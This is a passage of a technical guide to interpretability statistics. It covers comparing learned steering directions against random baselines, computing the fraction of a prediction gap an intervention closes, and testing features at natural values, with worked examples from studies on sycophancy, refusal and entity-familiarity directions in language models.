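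Testing several hypotheses increases the number of random directions needed. Luo and colleagues planned to compare one learned direction with three kinds of random direction at a significance threshold of 0.01. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 100 random directions of each kind, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they increased the number to 320. Jung and colleagues had a similar problem in a part of their study that did not involve steering. They made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 random resamples each, which gives a smallest possible p-value of about 0.0001, but the correction required the smallest to be below 0.00004. No comparison could have passed, so they report those results as descriptive only.

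If more draws are impractical, a researcher can assume that the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution. For a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the learned direction's effect must then lie about 5 standard deviations from the random average with 3 draws, or about 2.1 with 20. This result depends on the normality assumption, which three draws are far too few to check.

### Beating the average is not beating the tail

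A learned direction may have a larger effect than the average random direction but a smaller effect than many individual random directions. Suppose 100 random directions change a refusal rate by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the learned direction raises it by 6. The standard error of the random average is 5/√100 = 0.5, so the learned direction's effect is 12 standard errors above that average. But if the random effects are normally distributed, about 12 of the 100 random directions raise the rate by 6 points or more, so the rank test gives a p-value of about 0.13.

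The two comparisons need different numbers of draws. Gao and colleagues used five random vectors in their experiments on answer letters. With the original letters, the standardised effect of steering was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever random vector they compared it with, so five were enough for a stable average. But five draws are too few to estimate how large an effect one random vector in 20 would have.

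The average effect of steering with random directions can be close to zero even when each direction has a large effect. A uniformly random direction is as likely to be r as −r, and so is a direction with shuffled signs. If the output responds roughly in proportion to the edit, the effects of r and −r cancel in the average. The average therefore mainly reveals effects that do not depend on the sign, such as general disruption. To find out whether a random direction could produce the learned direction's effect, we have to look at the spread of effects across random directions.

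### SteerCheck: how far shuffled directions resemble the original

Shuffling the signs seems to be a stricter test, because it keeps the examples and the method and removes only the labels. Each pair of examples gives a difference between two activations, dᵢ, and the learned direction is the average of these differences. To shuffle the signs, we reverse each difference with probability one half and average again. Luo and colleagues found that the result often points in nearly the same direction as the original, or nearly the opposite one, although we might expect the two to be unrelated.

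Suppose, for example, that every difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction u and a component of length 4 in another direction that varies from pair to pair. Each difference then has length 5. With 100 pairs, the true average is close to 3u. If we randomize the signs before averaging, the shared components mostly cancel, typically leaving about 3/√100 = 0.3 along u. But the other components also cancel, so the whole average has a length of only about 5/√100 = 0.5. When we scale it up to match the learned direction, its cosine with u is typically about 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in size, with either sign. Using 10,000 pairs would shrink both numbers by the same factor and leave the typical cosine at about 0.6 in size.

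In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs and u is the learned direction at length 1. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A, which requires only the stored activations. They checked the formula in 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine was between 0.44 and 0.92, and A predicted it well.

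The main experiment used a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Adding this direction at layer 28 raised the logit difference in favour of the less sycophantic of two answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 test items. The table compares the direction with 320 random directions of each kind, all matched for disruption.

| Random directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Draws that matched or beat the learned direction | Standard deviation of cosine with it | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
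|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight main components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The learned direction beat the first two kinds at the preset 1 per cent threshold. Against shuffled signs, it missed that threshold, with a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. But the four shuffled directions that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. They are nearly copies of the learned direction, so their success is weak evidence that its effect comes from something else. Luo and colleagues keep the failed result and point out that the test may still be statistically valid, since it compares the real labels with random ones, and a random labelling can give nearly the same direction.

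A steering direction can beat shuffled directions. In a later experiment, directions for continuing an English text in French passed all three comparisons in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That experiment used a different shuffle, which reversed exactly half the pairs in each block of 16.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the effects of all 960 random directions varied with their cosine with the learned direction. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the learned direction's effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85 per cent. Many quite different directions work almost as well. Matching for disruption may explain part of this. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the learned one and the rest of it doesn't affect the output. At equal length, it would have about 30 per cent of the learned direction's effect. But it would also cause less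 disruption, so matching would raise its coefficient until the shared part was as large as in the original edit, which would restore the whole effect. Luo and colleagues calculated these cosines after seeing the main results, and the comparison covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Even the uniformly random directions had 26.5 per cent of the learned direction's effect on average. Subtracting this average from the learned direction's effect to correct for general disruption would probably remove too much. Adding the learned direction changed the logit difference by +4.23, and subtracting it changed the difference by −3.90. The part of the effect that does not depend on the sign is (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or about 0.17, only 4 per cent of the total.

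### How Far Can You Steer?: a comparison in 109 settings

Raj (2026), in the preprint *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared learned and random directions more widely, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The learned directions were differences of means. Raj chose the layer for each behaviour on validation data, then picked the dose that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit. Steering in both directions under three such limits gave 109 different settings.

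On new test questions, steering changed the probability of the intended one of two answers by 0.124 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The effect had been 0.125 on the validation data, so choosing the best settings had barely inflated it. Raj then tried 20 random directions of each of three kinds in every setting. To match for disruption, he accepted a random direction if its divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10 per cent of the learned direction's.

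| Random directions | Average effect, lowest and highest of the four models | Settings where the learned direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Matched disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled signs | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |

The three baselines differ in how hard they are to beat, even though all three random averages are close to zero. The last column shows that the learned direction did not clearly exceed the largest effects of the shuffled directions in 30 of the 109 settings, and in 15 of 32 for Llama 3.1. Given Luo and colleagues' result, some of the 20 shuffled directions were probably close to the learned one, which may explain this. Raj does not report their cosines, so we cannot check.

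With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile usually lies between the largest and second-largest values. A direction no better than random would exceed it between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, not the nominal 2.5 per cent, so Raj treats these counts as descriptive. The 109 settings are also not independent, because many share a learned direction and differ only in dose or sign. Still, chance alone would produce about 5 to 11 successes, far fewer than any of the three counts.

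The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. Raj also had a language model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 4. For hallucination, the average rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Steering that beats random directions on one output measure therefore may not have a specific effect on another.

### What beating a random baseline establishes

If a learned direction beats enough random directions of equal length, we can conclude that its effect depends on the direction as well as the size of the edit. If the random directions are also matched for disruption, general damage is an unlikely explanation too. A direction that beats the covariance baseline does more than move the activation along lines where it often varies. If it beats the shuffled baseline, its effect depends on the labels as well as the choice of examples. A latent that beats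 other latents from the same autoencoder has an effect that the autoencoder's directions do not all share.

None of these comparisons can show that the labels mean what the researcher thinks. Luo and colleagues tested directions for reducing sycophancy on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering favoured the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, which suggests that the direction promoted disagreement with the user instead of accuracy. A random direction promotes neither, so comparing against one cannot show which of the two the steering direction promotes.

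The comparisons also don't show that the model uses the direction, because steering tests whether the direction can control the behaviour, not whether the behaviour depends on it. Raj makes the same reservation about his 109 settings, where the effect is specific to the learned directions but they need not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

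## Calculating how much of a prediction gap an intervention closes

A comparison with random directions can show that an effect is specific to the learned direction, but not whether the effect is large. To judge its size, researchers often divide it by the prediction gap:

fraction closed = (intervened − baseline) / (target − baseline)

The baseline is the output measure without the intervention, and the target is its value in the other condition or model. The intervened value is the measure when the baseline run is repeated with the edit in place. Suppose a model refuses 20 per cent of a set of prompts before further training and 70 per cent afterwards. If steering the original model raises its refusal rate to 35 per cent, steering closes (35 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 30 per cent, of the gap.

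The formula also works in the other direction, with the further-trained model as the baseline and the original model, which refuses 20 per cent of the time, as the target. If ablating a feature in the further-trained model lowers the refusal rate from 70 to 60 per cent, the ablation closes (60 − 70) / (20 − 70), or 20 per cent, of the gap. The gap is the same size in both calculations, but the fractions need not agree because the edits start from different models.

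### Recovery and faithfulness

Work on activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, uses the same calculation under other names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the example of a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". They copy some of the clean run's activations into the corrupted run and measure the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The share of the gap between the two runs' logit differences that this closes is often called recovery. It is the fraction closed, with the corrupted run as baseline and the clean run as target.

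Recovery depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda used the same name task as Li and Janson, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added random noise to that token's vector, and in each case restored the same group of attention heads. Recovery was 104 per cent with the replaced name and 49 per cent with the noise. They suspect that the noise also disrupted later heads, which normally copy the right name, so restoring the earlier heads was no longer enough.

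The patched run should not always be expected to reach the clean run's value. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked a Qwen model for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a clean prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the activations carried the position of the larger number, not the number itself. They therefore measured the logit difference between 3 and 10. But the clean prompt does not contain a 3, so matching the clean run's value has no special significance, and they call their denominator only a "rough scale".

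Faithfulness is a related measure for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components thought to carry out a task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains. One common version divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which sets the baseline at zero. Marks and colleagues first subtract the fully ablated model's value from both. If the full model's logit difference is 3.0, the circuit's is 2.4 and the fully ablated model's is 1.0, the circuit's faithfulness is 80 per cent by the first calculation and (2.4 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 70 per cent, by the second.

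Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two made all the same choices about what to ablate and how. Their experiments showed that small changes in these choices can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, so two percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

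### Fractions below 0 or above 1

The fraction closed can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so it is not a true proportion. It is negative when an intervention moves the output away from the target, and above 1 when the output overshoots the target.

Overshooting can happen because the dose was too high or because different parts of a model have opposing effects. Suppose a mediation analysis finds an indirect effect of +3 through a feature and a direct effect of −2. The total effect is +1, so the proportion mediated by the feature is 300 per cent. Romanescu (2026), in *Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference*, notes that the proportion mediated can fall below zero or rise above one whenever the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

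Opposing components also make a fraction near 1 harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that some attention heads consistently worsen a model's performance. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to a logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also produces 3, so its faithfulness is 100 per cent even though it omits much of the computation.

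*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that processes one type of ambiguous sentence. This circuit strongly exaggerates the model's preference, so its higher score does not make it a better account of the model than a circuit that scores 1. The distance from 1 is more informative here than the score itself.

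A very small gap can also produce extreme values. If the target is 0.02 above the baseline and an intervention raises the output by 0.05, it closes 250 per cent of the gap, although both changes may be negligible. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models that score whether two passages have the same author. Some of these models gave such similar scores to right and wrong matches that tiny changes became enormous percentages, so for their main results they counted how often the patched model still ranked the right passage above the wrong one. This count avoids dividing by a small gap, but it does not show how far each score moved.

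### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

With many prompts, we can either average the outputs and calculate one fraction, or calculate a fraction for each prompt and average those. The results can be very different. Suppose there are two prompts:

| Prompt | Gap | Change from the intervention | Fraction closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 300% |
| Average | 2.05 | 0.65 | 162.5% |

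The average of the two fractions is 162.5 per cent, but the ratio of the average change to the average gap is 0.65 / 2.05, or about 32 per cent. If gᵢ is the gap on prompt i and rᵢ is the fraction closed on that prompt, the ratio of averages is

Σ gᵢrᵢ / Σ gᵢ

So it is also an average of the separate fractions, but with each prompt weighted in proportion to its gap. Prompt 2 has only 0.1 / 4.1 of the weight, or about 2 per cent, compared with half in the plain average.

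The ratio of averages is usually the better choice for a prediction gap, because the gap is itself a difference between averages. The average of per-prompt ratios can depend almost entirely on a few prompts with very small gaps. When a model either shows a behaviour or does not, this average often can't be calculated, because the gap is zero on every prompt where the two conditions give the same result, and the ratio would require dividing by zero.

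Franz (2007) gives an extreme case in *Ratios*, a statistical guide for psychologists and neuroscientists. If the numerator and denominator are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more precise than a single ratio. The problem is milder when the gaps are larger and less variable, but the usual confidence interval for an average of ratios can still be much too narrow.

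### Logits, probabilities and counts

The same intervention on a single prompt can also close very different fractions of the gap, depending on the output measure. Suppose a model puts almost all its probability on two answers. The logit difference in favour of the right answer is −4 at baseline, −2 with steering and +1 in the target model. A logit difference of ℓ gives the right answer a probability of about 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ)).

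| Output measure | Baseline | Steered | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | 1 | 40% |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 14% |
| Log probability of the right answer | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.31 | 51% |
| Right answer is the most likely | no | no | yes | 0% |

All four percentages are correct. Steering raised the logit difference by 2 of the 5 units needed, but most of the rise in probability occurs near a logit difference of zero, which the steered model did not reach. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value.

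The share of the probability gap that an edit closes depends on which model we edit. If we ablate a feature in the target model and its logit difference falls by 2, from +1 to −1, the ablation also closes 40 per cent of the logit gap. But the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.269, which is 65 per cent of the probability gap. Someone who compared 14 per cent for steering with 65 per cent for ablation might think that the feature matters more in the target model, even though both edits moved the logit difference by the same amount.

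Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component of a transformer adds to the logits more or less directly. Zhang and Nanda also recommend it, partly because probabilities can hide harmful components. In one of their experiments, the right name had a probability of only 3 per cent in the corrupted run, so no edit could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. One head known to work against the right answer lowered that probability by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from the other heads, but it did stand out when they used the logit difference.

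The choice of measure can also change which part of a network seems most important. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL while it completed facts about a named subject. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at the name's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference can improve even when the model gets worse. Suppose an edit in the two-answer example damages the model so badly that every token in its vocabulary has the same logit. The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, which closes 80 per cent of the gap. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of the right answer falls from 1.8 per cent to 0.002 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the log probability of each answer separately.

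Many behaviours, such as refusing a request, have no single pair of logits to compare, so researchers count responses instead. A count only changes when a response crosses a threshold. An edit that moves every response four fifths of the way to the threshold closes none of the gap in the count, while a weak edit can close nearly all of it if most responses are already close to the threshold. The fraction of the gap closed in a count is therefore not an estimate of how far the underlying logits moved.

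### A worked example: following a passage instead of memory

The preprint *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) gives enough detail to work through a real case. Gupta and Gupta asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct questions along with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. The model sometimes followed the passage and sometimes answered from memory. Further training can make it follow the passage more often, and they wanted to know how much this depends on something already present in the model before that training.

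Before any further training, they computed a difference-of-means direction between questions where the model followed the passage and questions where it answered from memory, using the last token at layer 21 of 28. Separately, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make the preferred ones more likely. They then steered the starting model along the direction and compared it with the trained model.

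The test used 137 questions that the starting model answered correctly without a passage. An answer counted as following the passage if it contained the passage's answer and not the remembered one. The table converts the published rates into numbers of questions. The last column gives the KL divergence from the unsteered predictions at the steered position.

| Condition | Questions that followed the passage | Rate | Gap closed | KL divergence |
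|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64 | 0.467 | 0% | 0 |
| Steering, dose 20 | 78 | 0.569 | 35.0% | 0.076 |
| Steering, dose 30 | 80 | 0.584 | 40.0% | 0.170 |
| Steering, dose 40 | 77 | 0.562 | 32.5% | 0.303 |
| Preference training | 104 | 0.759 | 100% | not applicable |

At a dose of 30, the fraction closed is (0.584 − 0.467) / (0.759 − 0.467), or 40.0 per cent. Steering increased the number of answers that follow the passage by 16, and preference training increased it by 40. These are net numbers. At a dose of 25, for example, steering made 16 more answers follow the passage but stopped 2 others from doing so, for a net gain of 14.

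Gupta and Gupta also limit side effects by setting a maximum KL divergence of 0.1, taken from earlier work on refusal. The dose of 30 exceeds this limit. The largest tested dose below it, 20, closed 35.0 per cent of the gap. At that dose, steering gained 14 questions and lost none, and scores on two general tests, MMLU and ARC, changed by no more than about one standard error. At 30 and 40, the model also answered fewer questions correctly without a passage. The 35.0 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the gap steering can close without much other damage.

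Changing the prompt's wording closed nearly as much of the gap. When Gupta and Gupta attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the unsteered model followed the passage on 76 questions, or 55.5 per cent. This closed 12 of the 40 questions in the gap, or 30 per cent.

The rates also depend on a simple word search. One of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, mostly ones on which the word search and a language model judge had disagreed. For the 20 answers that came from edited models, the hand labels matched the word search in 75 per cent of cases and the judge in 95 per cent. The gap is only 40 questions wide, so one misclassified answer in the steered run changes the fraction closed by 2.5 percentage points.

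### Measuring from a random baseline

Steering with random directions of the same length gave a rate of 0.453, or 62 questions, slightly below the 64 without steering. We can take this into account in two ways:

- Compare the learned direction with the random ones, but keep the original gap: (80 − 62) / (104 − 64) = 45.0 per cent.
- Use the random result as the baseline throughout: (80 − 62) / (104 − 62) = 42.9 per cent.

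Both are higher than 40.0 per cent because the random directions slightly lowered the rate. If they had raised it to 72 questions, the two calculations would give 20 and 25 per cent. Half of the edit's apparent 40 per cent closure would then come from effects that random directions also produce.

The version that divides by the original gap is easier to interpret. Its denominator is still the difference that preference training made, and only the numerator changes, from the total effect of steering to the part beyond what random directions do. The other version divides by the difference between a model with a random vector added and a trained model with nothing added, which nobody set out to explain. Both versions should use a random result from the same dose as the steering result. At a dose of 20, the random result was 0.460, or 63 questions, so dividing by the original gap gives (78 −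 63) / 40, or 37.5 per cent.

### Keeping the scored questions fixed

The rate is also a ratio, and an intervention can change its denominator. Gupta and Gupta compared training methods mainly by their update rate, the number of answers that follow the passage divided by the number that follow either the passage or memory. This measure leaves out answers that follow neither. That is reasonable when they are about equally common in every condition, but steering can make them more common.

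Suppose we score 100 questions and try to make a model follow the passage less often by subtracting the learned direction:

| Steering | Follows the passage | Follows memory | Neither | Update rate | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Learned direction subtracted | 42 | 18 | 40 | 70% | 42% |

The learned direction stopped 18 more answers from following the passage than the random direction did, but its update rate is only 5 points lower because 20 more answers were excluded from the calculation.

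Gupta and Gupta found a distortion of this kind in their own results. Measured by the update rate, subtracting the direction appeared to lower passage-following by 4.0 percentage points in one experiment. When they used the same set of questions as the denominator in every condition, the reduction was 16.2 points. The correction also removed a false bump from their dose-response curve.

Steering can also change the list of questions, because the experiment covers only those the model can answer from memory. Gupta and Gupta therefore fixed the list using the unsteered starting model and kept it for every dose.

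A fixed denominator counts an answer that follows neither source the same way as one that follows memory. Subtracting the direction from the preference-trained model left 41 per cent of answers following neither source, compared with 27 per cent for a random direction, so part of the apparent reduction comes from losing clear answers. Gupta and Gupta report the share of these answers separately, which lets readers see how much of the reduction they might explain.

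### How uncertain the fraction is

The uncertainty in the fraction of a gap closed comes from both the change and the gap. Dividing the confidence interval for the change by the measured gap ignores the uncertainty in the gap, and Franz shows that this can give badly wrong intervals.

Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, takes both into account. Let y be the average change, x the average gap and ρ a possible value of the true fraction. If ρ is correct, y − ρx should differ from zero only by chance. We keep every ρ for which

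|y − ρx| ≤ 1.96 × √(s²ᵧ − 2ρsₓᵧ + ρ²s²ₓ)

where sᵧ and sₓ are the standard errors of the two averages and sₓᵧ is their covariance. The values we keep form an approximate 95 per cent confidence set. The covariance matters because the change and the gap share the same baseline run. An unusually low baseline makes both of them larger, and part of the error cancels in the ratio.

The published counts give a rough interval for Gupta and Gupta's 35.0 per cent. If the 14 questions that steering gained were all among those that preference training gained, and training lost none, the interval runs from about 20 to 50 per cent. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, it runs from about 17 to 58 per cent. So the data show that steering closed a substantial part of the gap, but not whether it closed a quarter or a half. The difference between 35.0 and 40.0 per cent is two questions.

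Fieller's method can give an unbounded confidence set when the gap is uncertain. Suppose the gap is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3, the change is 2 points with a standard error of 1, and the errors are independent. The estimate is again 40 per cent, but the confidence set includes every value above about 1 per cent and every value below about −210 per cent. This happens because the true gap could be zero or negative, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any value.

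The delta method, a common approximation, gives an interval from −21 to 101 per cent for the same data. Franz explains that any method that always gives a finite interval, as this one does, can be badly overconfident when the gap may be zero. The ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the fraction on random resamples of the prompts, has the same weakness. Both methods work well when the gap is many times its standard error. Bootstrap resampling should keep each prompt's baseline, intervened and target results together to preserve their covariance.

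Fieller's interval is finite only if the gap differs significantly from zero, which Che and Li require before testing a feature. Checking this on the same data used to calculate the fraction creates a smaller problem. A weak gap is more likely to pass if chance made it look larger, so fractions calculated from the weak gaps that pass tend to be too small. Checking for a gap on separate prompts avoids this.

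### Choosing the dose on the test questions

The 40.0 per cent figure comes from the most effective of several doses, all tried on the same 137 questions, so it is probably somewhat too high. The same problem arises when latents are chosen by their measured effect.

Suppose five doses all truly close 35 per cent of a gap, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five estimates would average about 47 per cent. In practice, neighbouring doses change many of the same answers, so their errors are similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the highest estimate would average about 39 per cent, which is still about 4 percentage points too high.

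If a researcher chooses the dose on some of the questions, all three values in the formula should come from the rest. If there are too few questions for that, the researcher can choose the dose on the even-numbered questions and measure its effect on the odd-numbered ones, then swap the halves and combine the results. Gupta and Gupta used an even–odd split to check their choice of layer in a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, but they don't describe doing this for the dose in the experiment above.

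The 35.0 per cent figure is less exposed to this bias. Gupta and Gupta picked the dose of 20 because it was the largest tested dose that met the limit on side effects, not because it closed the most of the gap.

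## Testing features at values the model produces itself

Steering can push a feature far beyond its natural range, the range of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. Suppose a latent takes values between 0 and 30 on ordinary text, and a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, z − 40) from the latent's value z. The neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input. If we steer the latent to 120, the neuron outputs 80, which may change the model's answer. That change would come through a neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs. To find out what the feature normally does, we have to set it to values that the model produces itself.

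### Steering with an "unknown entity" latent

Che and Li applied this idea to two latents that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. Ferrando and colleagues counted the name of a film, song, city or player as known if Gemma 2 2B got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One latent tends to be active at the last token of unknown names, and the other at the last token of known names. When Ferrando and colleagues steered with the first latent, the instruction-tuned version declined to answer almost every question about an unknown name.

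Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 such questions. They added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by 400, at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 33 to 79 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the increase, 40.5 to 51.5 percentage points). A language model labelled the responses. The word search used in the original work would have given a steered rate of 92 per cent.

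They then took 400 new questions about unknown names and set the latent to a chosen value, at the last token of the name only. This takes some care, because adding one unit of a latent's decoder direction does not usually raise its value by 1. The increase is g = w · v, where w is the latent's encoder weights and v its decoder direction. For this latent g is about 0.28. To move the value from p to z, the edit is therefore

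x′ = x + ((z − p) / g) v

where p is the encoder's output before small and negative values become zero. Going from the median of 4.8 to 15.5 takes about 38 units of the decoder direction. The published steering adds 400 units, which raises the value by about 113.

| Latent's value at the end of the name | Questions declined | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | |
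| 15.5, about the 95th percentile of natural values | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 196 of 400 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

Only the value outside the natural range clearly changed the model's behaviour. The two edits differed by 10.5 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.6.

The high value raised the latent about ten times as far as the natural value did. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, the natural value would raise the rate by about 1.1 points, which fits the result well. The result therefore does not prove that the high value works through a different computation. Either way, the latent has little effect at that token within its natural range.

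The number of edited tokens also matters. The published steering brought the latent to about the same value at the end of the name as the experiment with natural values did, but it raised the rate by 46 points instead of 12. Most of its effect therefore depends on editing the later tokens as well. The experiment with natural values did not edit those tokens, so it did not measure what effect natural values would have there.

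Che and Li tested the known-entity latent using pairs of names for the same thing. For example, the model answers more accurately about "Battlefield Play4Free" than about the same game when it is called "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole activation from the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

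An edit within the natural range can have a large effect. Che and Li set the activation's component along a refusal direction to its average on prompts that tell the model to refuse, and refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts. So this kind of test does not always produce weak results like those for the two latents.

### Installation, removal and rescue

A value near the top of the natural range is still somewhat arbitrary. A closer test of a prediction gap uses the values that the feature takes on the two inputs being compared. In the notation of the nurse example, with c₀ as an input that lacks the behaviour and c₁ as a matched input that shows it, Y(c₀, Z₁) is the output on c₀ when the feature has its value from c₁. The gap is the average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). With bars for averages over pairs, the two copying tests are:

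- Installation = [Ȳ(c₀, Z₁) − Ȳ(c₀, Z₀)] / gap
- Removal = [Ȳ(c₁, Z₁) − Ȳ(c₁, Z₀)] / gap

Downstream rescue starts by damaging the behaviour. The experimenter edits an earlier layer on input c₁ so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores the feature to Z₁ at its own layer while the earlier edit stays in place:

- Rescue = [Ȳ(damaged, feature restored) − Ȳ(damaged)] / [Ȳ(c₁, Z₁) − Ȳ(damaged)]

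The rescue score divides by the damage rather than the prediction gap, so a rescue of 0.5 and a removal of 0.5 can mean very different changes in the output.

Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how the calculation works. They computed a difference of means between known and unknown names at the name's last token in layer 15, then tested it on 400 pairs of other names. Without edits, the model declined 120 questions about known names and 299 about unknown ones, a gap of 179.

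| Test | Questions declined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation: known names with values from unknown ones | 280 | (280 − 120) / 179 | 0.89 |
| Removal: unknown names with values from known ones | 287 | (299 − 287) / 179 | 0.07 |
| Rescue: damage in layer 12, then restore layer 15 | 249, then 262 | (262 − 249) / (299 − 249) | 0.26 |

Che and Li ran the same tests on a difference of means in Gemma, and ran installation and removal on the two published latents. They also tested 147 subject-verb agreement latents that Marks and colleagues had identified in Pythia-70M. Nearly all the sentences in the released test set for these latents repeated material from the training set, so Che and Li wrote 232 new pairs with different nouns. The table gives the fractions with their 95 per cent confidence intervals.

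| Feature | Gap | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 7.32 logits | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 44.8 points | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
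| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not tested |

The published latents closed little of the gap, and all four of their intervals include zero. But the Gemma test had only 148 pairs and a gap of 41 questions, so the fractions closed come from net changes of two to eight questions. The upper ends of the intervals are between 0.24 and 0.39, so the latents could account for perhaps a third of the gap, though not most of it.

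The sizes of the edits help explain why steering looked so much stronger. The unknown-entity latent is on average only 4.6 units higher on unknown names than on matched known ones. The published steering raises it by about 113 units, about 25 times as much, and does so at more tokens.

Gemma may still use familiarity at this point, despite the weak results. On the same pairs, removing the difference-of-means direction eliminated 61 per cent of the gap. A single latent seems to capture only a small part of whatever that direction represents.

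In Llama, the natural value of the known–unknown direction is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour hardly depends on the direction. In Gemma, the direction is more necessary for the behaviour than sufficient to produce it. Later layers may have compensated, lowering the removal result in Llama and the rescue results in both models. The Gemma rescue result is also very uncertain, because the rescue restored the behaviour on only 2 of the 22 questions where the damage had changed it.

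The agreement latents did well on all three tests. Random sets with the same number of latents and similar firing rates changed the logit difference by at most 0.65, compared with about 7 for the selected set, even though the selected set's edits were only about twice as large. But this test was easier in one respect, because the 147 latents are spread over the outputs of all six layers of a very small model, including the last, which feeds directly into the logits. A single direction in a middle layer has much less control over the model's final output.

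### How the value is written into the model

Even when the feature, the site and the requested value are fixed, we can make the edit in several ways. For example, suppose we want to raise the value of a hypothetical latent by 3. Its encoder weights are (1, 0), so it responds only to the first coordinate of the activation, and its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | Change in the activation | Increase in the latent's value |
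|---|---|---|
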